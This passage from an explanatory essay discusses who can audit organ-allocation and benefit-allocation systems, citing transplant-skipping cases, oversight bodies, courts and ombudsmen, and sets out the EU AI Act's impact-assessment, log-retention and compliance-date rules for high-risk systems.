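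Organ patients can do very little of this, because they seldom know where they ranked or that they were skipped. Marcus's mother learned the full story from journalists. Katherine Screws, whose case Neergaard describes, waited years in Arizona for an intestine until a procurement organisation showed her how much hospitals differ in the organs they accept. She moved to a hospital across the country and had her transplant within weeks. If patients received monthly statements, the statements could also list the offers their hospital declined and the times they were passed over, so many more patients could question those decisions.

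### Who can audit

The body closest to a system has the best data, but it may also have reasons not to investigate thoroughly. The transplant network's oversight committee consists largely of transplant doctors and procurement officials, and it closed without action more than 99.5% of the skipping cases it reviewed. Its members are volunteers, and the network's then president said they had difficulty judging why staff had skipped someone. Regulators had known since 2022 that skipping was increasing, but HRSA ordered the network to act only after the New York Times sent the agency a summary of findings from its analysis of more than 500,000 transplants.

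Journalists and researchers could do that work because the United States keeps a national transplant registry and shares its data, but they can't compel anyone to explain a decision. Courts can, as they did over Idaho's care budgets, but they move slowly and someone has to sue first. An ombudsman can investigate without a lawsuit and at no cost to the complainant, although an agency may only "note" the recommendations, as Australia's health department did over its aged-care tool. An allocator that affects many people should expect scrutiny from all of these groups, and should keep data that outsiders can use without its help.

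The EU AI Act makes some of this compulsory. Its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, and to grant, reduce or withdraw them. It also covers AI that prioritizes emergency calls or triages emergency patients. Organ allocation isn't listed by name.

Before first using a listed system, a public body or a private provider of public services must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system and how often, which groups it could affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how the organisation will respond to any harm, including how it will handle complaints. The organisation must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment is mostly a forecast, so it can't replace a later check of actual refusals.

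For that check, the Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short. Nobody noticed Australia's unlawful cancellations for about 17 months, and by then an agency that kept logs for only six months would have deleted nearly a year of evidence. An allocator should keep its logs at least until the last deadline for an appeal or lawsuit has passed.

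These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems on the list, because of the same postponement that affected the right to an explanation. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they change the design significantly before then.
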